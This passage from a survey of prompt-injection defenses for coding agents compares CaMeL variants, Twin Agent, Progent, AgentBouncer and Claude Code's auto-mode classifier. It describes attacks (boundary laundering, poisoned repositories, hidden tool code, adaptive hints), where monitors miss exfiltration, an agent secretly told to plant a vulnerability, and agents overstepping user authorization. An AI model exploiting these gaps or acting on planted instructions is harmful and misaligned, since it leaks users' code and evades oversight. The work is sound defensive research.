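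CaMeL's policies consider one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about the order of steps. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT, published in September 2026, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It turns the plan into a map of every path that the program could take, and a program called a model checker tests the paths against rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time. For a coding agent, one rule might be

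Always(open_draft ⇒ secret_scan_done),

which means that the agent may never open a draft unless it has already scanned for secrets. If some path breaks the rule, the model checker returns that path as a counterexample, and the privileged model can use it to repair the plan. CaMeL's own checks still apply when the plan runs.

CaMeLoT could fully express 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo. Most of the others depend on facts known only during the run, such as who can read a file. In the test on 97 tasks, 22 failed under both systems because the plan didn't do what the user wanted. The two systems had the same outcome on 59 of the other 75. On its own, CaMeLoT completed 51 tasks, while CaMeL completed 49, so checking in advance made little difference to usefulness.

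Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote seven unsafe plans for a company's security team, such as disconnecting a computer without approval. They deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Neither test included prompt injection, so the results show what CaMeLoT can check but not how many attacks it would stop.

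CaMeLoT may also reject safe plans, because it treats any value of uncertain origin as untrusted and ignores the conditions on branches and loops. It doesn't help with the stalled bug fix, since the privileged model still has to write the plan before seeing any test output.

### Several agents working together

A coding agent may hand work to other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed in October 2026 that running CaMeL in each agent separately doesn't protect the whole group. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications. One agent fetches the applications from a database, where an attacker has hidden an instruction, and another sends the message.

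The coordinating agent's privileged model never sees the applications, but its plan inserts the summary into the request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats the request as coming from its user, so its privileged model reads the hidden instruction and adds a step that emails the applicants' data to the attacker. Each agent has followed its own plan, but untrusted text has become a trusted instruction by passing between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They proved that it is possible in any group where a main agent delegates to others, at least one tool returns untrusted data, and the agents can include a tool's results in their requests to each other.

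Their repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Agents must pass untrusted values as variables, which keep their labels and are hidden from the receiving agent's privileged model. In the bug-fix task, a coordinating agent could ask another to "summarize the attached report" and pass the stranger's text as a variable.

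They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacks on each model in each setup. All policies were off, so the test covered control-flow integrity but not rules about recipients.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
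| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

In each agent, all the attacks that succeeded despite CaMeL used boundary laundering. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so this benchmark can't show whether it would benefit from the defense. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed against it.

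The usefulness evaluation used AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, excluding 29 impossible ones. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Better models may therefore reduce the loss further, although even a perfect planner can't have test results in advance.

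Multi-CaMeL extends CaMeL's interpreter, so it inherits the leak through branches not taken. It avoids the leak through CaMeL's retry loop because it doesn't retry failed plans. The proof that Multi-CaMeL protects the whole group assumes that the interpreter recognizes every instruction that depends on a tool's output, but the current version may miss some.

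## Separating privileges in open-ended debugging

CaMeL gets stuck on an open-ended bug fix because its privileged model has to write the plan before any test has run. An agent that chooses each command after seeing the previous result avoids this problem, but it needs facts from the bug report at unpredictable points. If a quarantined model reads the report, it has to pass some of what it learns to the model that acts, even though an attacker may have written the report.

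### What may cross

The strictest design lets nothing from the untrusted input reach the acting model. The model is told that there is a bug but not what it is, and in a repository with thousands of files it can only guess. Costa and colleagues rank the less strict designs by how much information an answer can carry, from yes or no, to a choice from a list, to free text. The table applies this ranking to the bug-fix task, assuming a project of 1,000 files with 1,000 lines each and text made of 95 printable characters.

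| What may cross | Example | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0 bits |
| A yes or no | Does the program crash? | 1 bit |
| A choice from a list | One of 52 types of bug | 5.7 bits |
| A location, as numbers | File 412, lines 80 to 95 | 30 bits |
| A text of 100 characters | Export fails with a KeyError when the customer's name contains an apostrophe. | 657 bits |

The form of the answer matters as well as the amount. Even a few words can contain an instruction that the receiving model might follow, which three numbers can't. A long list of numbers could still encode a message, so designers should limit the length of any lists they allow.

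"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections", which Willison discussed, suggests passing information in a form more expressive than numbers but more restricted than free text. A quarantined model converts untrusted documentation into a formal description of a library's functions, for example with names of at most 30 characters. The coding agent learns how to call the library but loses the explanations and examples. According to the paper, an injection is unlikely to survive the conversion, but this is not guaranteed. A bug report would lose more than documentation does, because its main content is an explanation of what went wrong.

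All these limits restrict what an attacker can tell the acting model. If an attacker still misleads the model, only the sandbox and the credentials limit what it can send through the four outbound channels.

### Passing on a location instead of a description

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, allow only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list that the designer has vetted. They call the set of values that crosses a handoff. The current version of the paper, from May 2026, describes a bug-fixing agent that works as follows:

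1. A quarantined agent reads the bug report and explores a copy of the repository.
2. It fills in the handoff, which contains the type of bug, the expected size of the fix and a list of suspicious regions of code. Each region has a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as "suspected to contain the bug".
3. A planning agent, which hasn't seen the report, uses the handoff and a clean copy of the repository to write three possible plans in ordinary language.
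4. A judge model, which has seen the report, compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
5. The privileged agent receives the handoff and that plan, and fixes the bug in another clean copy.

The plans can be ordinary text because the models that wrote them have not read the untrusted input. The judge can only choose one of three plans, so its choice gives whoever wrote that input less than two bits of influence.

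Jacob and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2 on 180 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. An injection in the bug report instructed the agent to create an unrelated file. The undefended agent solved 68.3% of the tasks and followed 98.9% of the injections. The defended agent followed none but solved only 45.0% of the tasks, about a third fewer. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to the importance of natural language in real bug reports. A line number identifies where to look but doesn't describe the correct behavior.

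Their two other agents, both using GPT-4o, lost no performance, because nearly everything their tasks needed could be expressed as numbers or choices from a list. One shopped online and received each product review as two scores. The other arranged meetings by email and received the other person's suggested times as choices from a fixed set of slots. Of the three tests, only the meeting test measured data theft. The undefended agent leaked private calendar entries in 63% of email threads, and the defended agent leaked them in none.

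In the bug-fix task, the design has a weakness that the file-creation attack wouldn't reveal. The quarantined agent runs shell commands in its copy of the repository, so it has access to the private source code while reading the stranger's text. If its container has a network connection, the stranger could get it to send out the code without reaching the privileged agent. An operator would have to withhold both network access and secrets from the quarantined agent.

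A manipulated handoff can also be well formed but wrong. A hostile report could lead to a handoff that directs the privileged agent to a working login check and classifies it as faulty logic. Jacob and colleagues treat such deception as separate from prompt injection and don't claim to prevent it. They also needed considerable testing to find a handoff that worked for bugs, and another kind of task would need a new handoff.

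In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) let the agent define the handoff as it works. The agent sees a web page with placeholders over everything that strangers could have written. When it needs hidden content, it writes a question and chooses the type of answer, and a quarantined model replies in that type. On 41 kinds of task in GitLab, a code-hosting service similar to GitHub, this method preserved most of the undefended agent's task success.

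The agent failed on questions such as what new feature an issue requests, because the answer is a sentence. It completed the tasks it had failed when a person could approve extracted text before the agent read it. A developer might be willing to approve text for one bug report, but they would then have to notice a well-disguised injection themselves.

The masking also depends on the page's elements being labeled correctly. When a model had to infer from the structure of GitLab's pages which elements strangers could write, it missed about one in ten kinds of untrusted element. An attacker can also still supply a false answer of the right type. If the agent relies on such answers to choose a repository, it may choose the wrong one, and a post that would have been harmless in the right repository could leak information.

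### Twin Agent

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) allows short pieces of free text. It uses two nearly identical agents. The Explore Agent reads the bug report but can't run commands, and the Safe Agent runs commands but can't see the report. Both see the repository and the output of every command.

At each step, the Explore Agent writes the command it would run next, which the system never executes. It then judges whether the Safe Agent could choose the same command without knowing more about the report. If so, the Explore Agent sends nothing. Otherwise, it sends a hint of at most 100 characters, containing only facts from the report. A detector, a model prompted to look for injections, blocks suspicious hints. The Safe Agent reads the remaining hints with a reminder that they are untrusted background information, then chooses and runs a command.

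The idea comes from data compression, where a sender can save space by transmitting only the difference from what the receiver already has. Let *T* be the trusted information, *U* the untrusted report and *I* the history of the run. An undefended agent π would choose its next action from all three, while the Safe Agent πₛ has a hint *H* in place of *U*. Hu and colleagues want the hint that minimizes

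*D*(πₛ(*T*, *H*, *I*), π(*T*, *U*, *I*)), subject to length(*H*) ≤ 100,

where *D* measures how much the two actions differ. Nothing in the system calculates *D*. The formula states the aim, and the Explore Agent's instructions approximate it.

This arrangement suits debugging because the Explore Agent can choose each hint based on the Safe Agent's progress. It might first pass on the error message, and mention the apostrophe only after the Safe Agent has found the export code. The quarantined agent in Jacob and colleagues' design, by contrast, has to guess at the start which details will matter.

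Hu and colleagues evaluated Twin Agent on SWE-bench-injected, which they made by adding hostile instructions to 232 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite. The instructions were either to write a code word to a file or to delete a file. All the agents used GPT-5.2.

| Agent | Task success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Two models, no communication | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |

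Hu and colleagues suggest that Twin Agent may have done slightly better than the undefended agent because its context was shorter and cleaner. The difference is only three tasks, so chance explains it equally well. More importantly, the defense did not measurably reduce task success, although it roughly doubled the model fees for each task.

The middle row is a poor measure of what earlier defenses could do, because its acting agent never learns what the bug is and so was almost certain to fail every task. Jacob and colleagues' design is a fairer comparison. It used the same model on a similar selection of bugs and kept about two thirds of the undefended agent's task success. But the two selections differ and the research teams overlap, so an independent test of both designs on the same tasks would be useful.

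Hu and colleagues also compared Twin Agent with CaMeL on AgentDojo, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and hints of up to 200 characters. Twin Agent completed 62.9% of the tasks, CaMeL 30.9% and an undefended agent 61.9%. Attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time against Twin Agent, never against CaMeL and 41.5% against the undefended agent. To save computation, they let CaMeL's privileged model try each plan only three times instead of the usual ten. They note that CaMeL's original paper reported a completion rate of about 35%, so the fewer attempts seem to account for about four points of the 32-point gap.

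The average combines uneven results. Twin Agent did better than the undefended agent on travel and banking tasks, but its success on Slack tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%. The comparison also leaves out the benefits of CaMeL's extra restrictions. CaMeL can refuse to send a document to an address that came from an untrusted source, whereas Twin Agent has no rule about recipients.

On 60 customer-records and finance tasks from a third benchmark, DecodingTrust-Agent, 3.3% of fixed attacks still succeeded against Twin Agent with each of two models, compared with 10.0% and 26.7% without it.

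### An attack tuned to the hints

Twin Agent's security depends on the assumption that, with current models, an attacker can't easily find a text that fits in a hint, gets past the detector and persuades the Safe Agent. Hu and colleagues tested this with an adaptive attack. They used another model to develop 20 hostile hints, with knowledge of the detector's instructions, and then wrote bug reports that told the Explore Agent to pass these hints on.

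In a separate test, the Explore Agent relayed all 20 attacks, so the attacker controlled it completely. The Safe Agent resisted all 20 in single-step tests, but full debugging runs exposed failures that those tests missed. At least one hostile hint passed the detector in 57 of the 232 tasks, and the Safe Agent carried out the attacker's action in 11 of the 232 (4.7%).

In the failure the paper describes, the hostile hint looked like an ordinary bug description. Such hints are hard to filter out because legitimate bug reports are also strangers' claims that the code needs changing. The Safe Agent usually checked these claims against the repository and rejected the false ones.

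Hu and colleagues took the 11 tasks where the attack had succeeded and reran each one five times. The attack failed in all 55 runs, and they conclude that the original successes were largely random. That is somewhat reassuring for a company that receives one hostile report, but an attacker who can file many has more chances to succeed. If each report had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 20 reports would succeed about 62% of the time. The true risk could also be higher, since the researchers didn't tune the attack over whole runs because of the expense.

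An operator can reduce the risk by shortening the hints. Hu and colleagues tested limits of 50, 100 and 200 characters, and no limit, and found that longer hints helped both the agent and the attacker. They measured usefulness on only 20 tasks, so one task changes the result by five percentage points. The best limit for other projects may not be 100 characters. Removing either the detector or the reminder also made the Safe Agent easier to attack.

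### Stolen data and poisoned repositories

Neither bug-fixing experiment tested exfiltration. The attacks on Twin Agent wrote or deleted files, and the attack on Jacob and colleagues' agent created a file. An agent that refuses to delete a file might still read a key and send it out, especially if the request resembles a normal debugging step. Twin Agent's safeguards are also worded for the attacks in the test and don't mention sending out private data. The reminder warns the Safe Agent about risky commands and unauthorized changes to the repository, and the detector looks for hints that could cause changes unrelated to the bug.

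Some evidence on theft comes from a simpler setting. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, planted a made-up secret in a single-step agent and found that separating the model that plans from the one that reads reduced leaks to 0% while preserving 90% of the agent's usefulness. Their experiments used small or older models, such as GPT-4o, and involved no debugging. They also found that rewording an attack could change its success rate from 0% to 100%, which is a reason to be cautious about any result based on two fixed injections.

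In the bug-fix task, the Safe Agent would have the private source code and could push a branch and reply to the reporter. A hostile hint might persuade it to include private code in the reply, and nobody knows how often that would work. If the Safe Agent can open the public issue to post its reply, it can also read the full untrusted report, and the separation is lost. The operator would need a tool that posts a reply without returning anything from the page.

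Twin Agent does not protect against a poisoned repository. The Safe Agent reads source files and command output directly, so hostile text in a dependency, a test file or an error message reaches it without passing through a hint. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, coding agents leaked a secret by running a project's poisoned build or test files, with no injection needed. Twin Agent would run the same files. It therefore addresses attacks by a stranger who files a report, but not by the publisher of a package that the project installs.

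Jacob and colleagues argue formally that an injection in the report can't reach their privileged agent if the designer has chosen safe types and the repository is clean. Hu and colleagues offer no such guarantee. They acknowledge that stronger attacks might defeat Twin Agent, and a change of model could make it safer or less safe.

### Hiding command output as well

A designer can protect against hostile command output by hiding it from the acting model too. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of this approach in a different setting, where several GPT-5.4 agents fix separate issues in one shared repository. In its dual-LLM defense, a quarantined model summarizes the result of every tool call, and the acting model sees only the summary.

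When there was no attack, the agents resolved 55.5% of the issues without the defense and 46.5% with it. Comparing the same 50 groups of issues with and without the defense gives a loss of 9.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.0). Hagag and colleagues found that the summaries left the acting model with poorer information. This is plausible for debugging, which can depend on the exact wording of an error or one line of a long log.

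The security result is less informative about prompt injection, because one agent in this test had secret instructions from the start to insert a vulnerability while fixing its own issue. The defense reduced the attack's success rate from 72% (36 of 50) to 48% (24 of 50). The paper doesn't mark this drop as significant, although it is larger than chance would usually produce. A dual-LLM design is very unlikely to stop such an attack, because the hostile instructions are in the agent's trusted prompt and don't arrive through a tool. Hagag and colleagues also used fixed attacks, which they say probably makes defenses look better than they are.

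The quarantined model's summaries are free text with no strict length limit, so a hostile instruction could survive in one. The model is prompted to describe such instructions neutrally, but this protects the system only if the model complies.

The two experiments differ too much to compare the 9.2-point loss directly with Twin Agent's lack of any measured loss. But they draw the boundary in different places, which probably explains part of the gap. Twin Agent hides one document from the acting agent and lets it read all output from its commands. On AgentDojo, Hu and colleagues hid all tool output and still saw no loss on average, but those tasks have no compiler errors or test logs. Repeating SWE-bench-injected with command output hidden would show how much of Twin Agent's debugging success depends on trusting the repository.

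## Fixed rules and case-by-case permission decisions

Twin Agent and ORBIT limit what the acting model reads. The model's commands still need permission to open files, start programs and use the network, whatever it has read. An operator can set these permissions before the run, or have a person or program decide on each action during the run. An attacker can't get an exception to a fixed rule through persuasion, but someone has to write the rule before knowing what the task will need. (The label checks in FIDES are also fixed rules, although they depend on where data came from.) A case-by-case decision can take the task into account, but the person or program making it can be fooled. Approval fatigue makes people unreliable, so several recent systems use a second model to decide.

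### Too loose and too tight

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives an example of why one permission list can't suit every coding task. An agent told to add a folder to the places where the shell looks for programs has to write to `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands that run when a shell starts. An agent told to update a README has no reason to touch that file, which an attacker could use to run code later. A single list must either block the first task or allow an unnecessary and risky write during the second.

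Lists that users write themselves tend to be too loose. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. It adds that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run any code and is therefore nearly as permissive.

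*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that by default the agent OpenCode permits most actions inside the project folder but asks the user before reading a `.env` file or going outside the folder. If the user chooses "always allow", OpenCode stores a pattern such as `git commit *` instead of permitting all shell commands. But it has no operating-system sandbox, so a test script that it has permission to run could presumably read the home directory without OpenCode asking the user.

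Strict rules enforced by the operating system avoid that gap but make agents less useful. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Under their strictest policy, the agent had no administrator rights, could write to only a few folders and could reach only allowlisted sites. Nobody told the agents about these limits, so they discovered them when something failed. Every model's completion rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%.

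Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbids. These can account for at most 7.9 points of any model's loss, so the models that lost 18 points also failed tasks that had a permitted solution. In most of the extra failures, the model ran out of time or gave a wrong answer.

Removing administrator rights may cause most of the loss. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 15.3 points from that alone and 18.0 under the full policy, while Grok 4.5 lost 9.0 and 7.1 respectively. If other models are similar, limiting file and network access, which matters more for preventing leaks, adds little to the loss. But Davidovich and colleagues tested no attacks, so their results don't show how many leaks the policy would have prevented.

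### Removing tools

A simple fixed rule is to give the agent fewer tools. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) compared Claude Code and Codex in three setups: with their usual tools, with a shell but no file-editing tools, and with a single tool that runs Python and shell code. They ran each of 100 SWE-bench tasks and 93 computation tasks three times in each setup.

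Success rates with the single tool and with the cheaper of the other two setups differed by at most three percentage points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The single tool cut costs by 24.6% for Claude Code on computation tasks and by 19.9% for Codex on SWE-bench. The other two cost differences, including a 14.4% increase for Claude Code on SWE-bench, were not significant.

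Removing these tools didn't reduce task success because the remaining tool could do the same work. For the same reason, removing them would barely hinder an attacker. A tool that runs arbitrary code can read any file and contact any server that the environment permits, and Yang and colleagues had turned off the agents' own sandboxes and permission prompts. Their result concerns the agent's interface and doesn't show that an agent can work without privileges. Removing a tool improves security only if it also removes access, as when an operator removes a connector that holds a token the task doesn't need.

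### Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a model write a separate policy for each task. Each rule in a policy allows or forbids one tool, under conditions on the tool's arguments. In the bug-fix task, a simplified rule might be:

```
allow post_reply
  when repo == "example/public-bugs" and issue == 812
```

Ordinary software checks every tool call against the policy. It applies the rules that forbid calls first, then those that allow them, and blocks any call that no rule covers. The agent normally receives an error message with the reason, so it can try something else. The policy can change during a run:

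1. Before the run, a model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. At this point it hasn't read any untrusted input.
2. After each tool call, a model decides whether the result might require a change of policy. It makes this decision without seeing the result. If the answer is yes, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.
3. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, determines whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one blocks.

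If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Otherwise the change needs approval. Hostile text may persuade the model to propose a wider policy, but it can't put that policy into effect.

In tests with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with little change in task success. On Agent Security Bench, another benchmark of simulated tasks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every wider policy in these tests to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore never blocked anything, and the low rates reflect how well the model wrote the policies.

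Keeping the first policy for the whole run reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%, so most of the benefit came from a policy fixed before the agent read anything. When a person reviewed the first policy and every update that widened it, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates widened the policy, so the reviewer would have few to read. Shi and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks, including one that told the model to permit whatever the attack needed. These attacks raised the success rate only marginally, even when updates were approved automatically.

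Progent has not been tested on SWE-bench. Its rules suit simple tools better than a shell because they can't control what a permitted script does. In the bug-fix task, the rule above would also let the agent quote private code in its reply. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need only the privileges the task requires.

### Code hidden inside a tool call

In one of Joos and Pradel's attacks, the agent receives a tool named `validate_patch`. The tool checks the format of a patch, as described, but also deletes a system file. Neither the call nor its output shows the deletion. A defense with access only to the prompt, the calls and their outputs can't stop this attack without also blocking many harmless calls. The same is true of a poisoned test suite, since the agent's command is just to run the tests.

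AgentBouncer therefore checks what a command does while it runs. The Linux kernel holds each system call that opens a file, starts a program, manages a process or uses the network. A decrypting proxy holds web requests, so AgentBouncer can also check the full address and contents of each one. For every held request, it goes through these steps:

1. It looks for an earlier decision on the same request in this run.
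2. It checks a preset list of 60 rules, which allow routine actions such as running system programs and reading shared libraries.
3. It looks for an earlier decision that covers a whole folder or group of web addresses. For example, after letting a test write one temporary file, the model may allow the rest of that temporary folder.
4. If nothing matches, a model decides. It reads the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call and the held request.

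The model is instructed to judge whether each request is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. It should refuse an unsafe request even if the task requires it. The less clearly necessary a request is, the surer the model has to be that it is safe.

A refusal makes one system call fail with a permission error, and the rest of the command can continue. For example, `ls` tries to read the system's list of users to print file owners' names. If AgentBouncer refuses, `ls` prints their numeric IDs instead. In runs without attacks, AgentBouncer refused something in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of harmless calls failed as a result.

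The preset rules and stored decisions also make the system fast and cheap enough to use. An average run involved 28,167 decisions, and the model made 7.8 of them. Joos and Pradel estimate that sending every request to the model would take 25.5 hours and cost about $13 per task. With the rules and stored decisions, AgentBouncer added 47 seconds to a one-minute run and cost less than half a cent.

### AgentBouncer against six alternatives

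*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging permission systems by wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as by attacks prevented. Joos and Pradel measured the first two alongside attack success. They chose 85 attack goals, such as stealing data, opening a remote connection or corrupting system files, and paired each with a real bug from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. The attacks arrived by four routes:

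- a hostile instruction added to the task description;
- a malicious tool;
- a planted script, with an instruction to run it;
- a poisoned repository, in which running the tests or importing the project starts the attack.

This made 340 attacks. The agent, mini-SWE-agent, used GPT-5.6 Luna. The two right-hand columns come from runs without attacks.

| Defense | What it checks | Attack success | Task success | Harmless calls that failed |
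|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.41% | 71.47% | None |
| AgentSpec | Tool calls, with handwritten rules | 28.82% | 63.53% | 25.87% |
| Llama Guard, prompt | The initial prompt, with a safety classifier | 84.12% | 75.29% | None |
| Llama Guard, tools | Each tool call, with the same classifier | 11.47% | 1.18% | 71.57% |
| Drift | Whether each call fits a plan | 83.53% | 67.06% | 1.04% |
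| AgentSentinel | Events inside a command, after they happen | 33.82% | 76.47% | 2.48% |
| AgentBouncer | System calls and web requests, before they happen | 10.59% | 72.94% | 0.25% |

Each task accounts for about 1.2 percentage points of the task success rate, so the small differences between AgentBouncer, AgentSentinel and the undefended agent could easily be due to chance.

Drift stopped about two thirds of the attacks in the task description but none of the attacks that came through the other three routes, where the harmful code was inside a tool or script. Llama Guard stopped most hidden attacks when it checked every tool call, but it did so by refusing so many calls that the agent fixed almost nothing.

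AgentSpec's rules were too strict in some cases and too loose in others. They blocked every command that started Python, which stopped many attacks but also kept the agent from testing its fixes. None of the rules matched the malicious tools, and 89.41% of the attacks using those tools succeeded. The overall result may overstate AgentSpec's effectiveness, because its developers had tuned the rules to the same collection that Joos and Pradel took their attacks from.

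AgentSentinel could detect hidden actions, but it stopped the program only after the action had happened. By then, 24 attacks had already done their full damage. A defense against leaks has to allow or block a transfer before the data leaves, because nobody can take back a key once the attacker has it.

### Preset rules without the model

Joos and Pradel then removed the model from AgentBouncer and refused everything that the 60 preset rules didn't allow. None of the 340 attacks succeeded, but 13.91% of harmless tool calls failed, and task success without attacks fell from 72.94% to 8.24%, or seven of 85 tasks. The agent never managed to change the project's source files, and these seven tasks counted only because SWE-bench accepts a patch submitted as text.

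The failure rate for tool calls understates the loss. About six in seven calls still worked, but the rules blocked every attempt to write a file, and a coding agent can't do its job without writing files.

This is strong evidence that the model was responsible for nearly all of AgentBouncer's usefulness, but not that every fixed policy would fail so badly. Joos and Pradel wrote the list to handle routine decisions without the model. An ordinary sandbox lets the agent write to the project folder, and adding that one rule would probably have let it complete many of the failed tasks. Davidovich and colleagues' policy is a more realistic example of strict fixed rules, and it lowered task success by 7 to 18 points. The two experiments used different tasks, so a good next test would be to run a well-written fixed policy on Joos and Pradel's 340 attacks.

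Letting the model decide restored the agent's usefulness but also let 36 attacks through. Most of these involved actions that weren't clearly harmful, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere. In five, the attacker's code wrote to `~/.bashrc`, and the model could see that the code was about to write to the file but not what it would write. Stored decisions caused two more. In one, the model had extended permission for a single harmless file to the whole `/sys` folder, and the attack later read another file there.

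### Data theft and adaptive attacks

Joos and Pradel report results for 100 network attacks, which include data theft, malicious downloads and remote connections, but they don't give a separate success rate for theft. AgentBouncer's model classified the connection as safe in two of the attacks, compared with 32 for AgentSentinel, which can't inspect a request's address or contents. In one theft attack, AgentBouncer's model usually allowed the program to read a configuration file but rejected every attempt to upload it to an unrelated server.

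In the bug-fix task, AgentBouncer would probably stop a direct upload of the cloud key. The public reply would be harder to catch, because the model would have to recognize private code in the text. Joos and Pradel also acknowledge that the model may miss code that causes damage later, for example on a build server.

The reported tests of AgentBouncer include no adaptive attacks. AgentBouncer withholds tool outputs from its model, but an attacker can influence the task description and the agent's stated reasons, both of which the model reads. Attacks that placed an instruction in the task succeeded 14.12% of the time, twice the rate for the other two routes. An attacker who knew the model's instructions could try to make a theft look necessary, so the success rate for a determined attacker could be higher than 10.59%.

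### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode also uses a model to make permission decisions, but it judges tool calls instead of system calls. Anthropic began making it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that read-only tools run without review, as do edits inside the project folder and actions that the user's narrow rules allow. A classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands and web requests. Claude Code suspends user rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code.

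Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes tool outputs because they may contain injections, and it removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to approve something harmful. AgentBouncer's model does receive those explanations. Claude Code's classifier has a fast first stage that tends to block and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first one flagged.

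| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed, of 1,000 artificial ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent is trying to help but does more than the user authorized, such as deleting shared branches when asked to tidy up. There were only 52 examples, so the true miss rate for these actions could be from about 9% to 30%. The 5.7% miss rate for data theft is more relevant to leaks, although real attacks may differ from the ones Anthropic generated.

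The second stage removes about 95% of the wrongful blocks but triples the number of missed thefts. After a wrongful block, the agent usually needs only one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person, or ends the run if nobody is there. A company with valuable code might accept more interruptions to miss fewer thefts, but without the second stage, the wrongful block rate of 8.5% would interrupt nearly every long run many times.

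In a later test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. People may be more careful with their own projects, but the gap is so large that auto mode is probably safer than an inattentive user. Apollo Research also attacked auto mode's classifier. After Anthropic strengthened it against some of those attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

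In another outside test, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode helps, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without it. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce fewer than one success.

Auto mode does much worse when it is unclear what the user has authorized. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an experiment that placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorized actions and blocked 19.8% of the authorized ones. The classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions that reached it, so unreviewed actions explain only part of the problem.

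Clear instructions can also be a problem if an attacker wrote them. *Ajar* (2026), which measures how much unneeded access defenses leave open, found that auto mode allowed every tested call when the user's message contained the instruction. The emailed prompt in Anthropic's phishing exercise reached Claude in the user's message. Anthropic says the classifier is now designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even if the user asks. It isn't clear whether *Ajar* tested any such calls.

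The approving model can still miss the effects of code it doesn't see. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that users had requested and auto mode allowed. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file, and the other ran a database update that also deleted three tables. The paper's alternative is to run the command in a sandbox first and give the approving model a short report of its actual effects. With this report, the model blocked both commands. Each decision took about 3.2 seconds, almost the same as without the report, and the sandbox added half a second to each allowed command. To prevent leaks, the trial run would need to hold back network requests, since an upload can't be undone.

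### Using both

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) proposes setting fixed outer limits on an agent's permissions before a task starts and enforcing forbidden combinations during the run, when software can check what the agent has actually done. Some permissions are dangerous only in combination, such as reading private files and posting in public. If an operator removes one of the two in advance, an agent that legitimately needs both can't finish. The paper warns that an attacker might be able to bypass the checks made during the run.

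In the bug-fix task, the company can use fixed rules to block access to the cloud key, the other private repositories and unknown servers, none of which the agent needs. A model could then decide less predictable questions, such as whether an unfamiliar package site is safe or whether a script may write outside the project folder. If the model made a mistake, the fixed rules would still protect the cloud key. Anthropic also argues that model-based checks aren't enough on their own.

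The public reply still needs a case-by-case decision. Auto mode now checks whether a push or pull request would go to a public repository, and its classifier is designed to flag private code being sent there. A similar check on comments could catch copied code, but a paraphrase would be harder to recognize.
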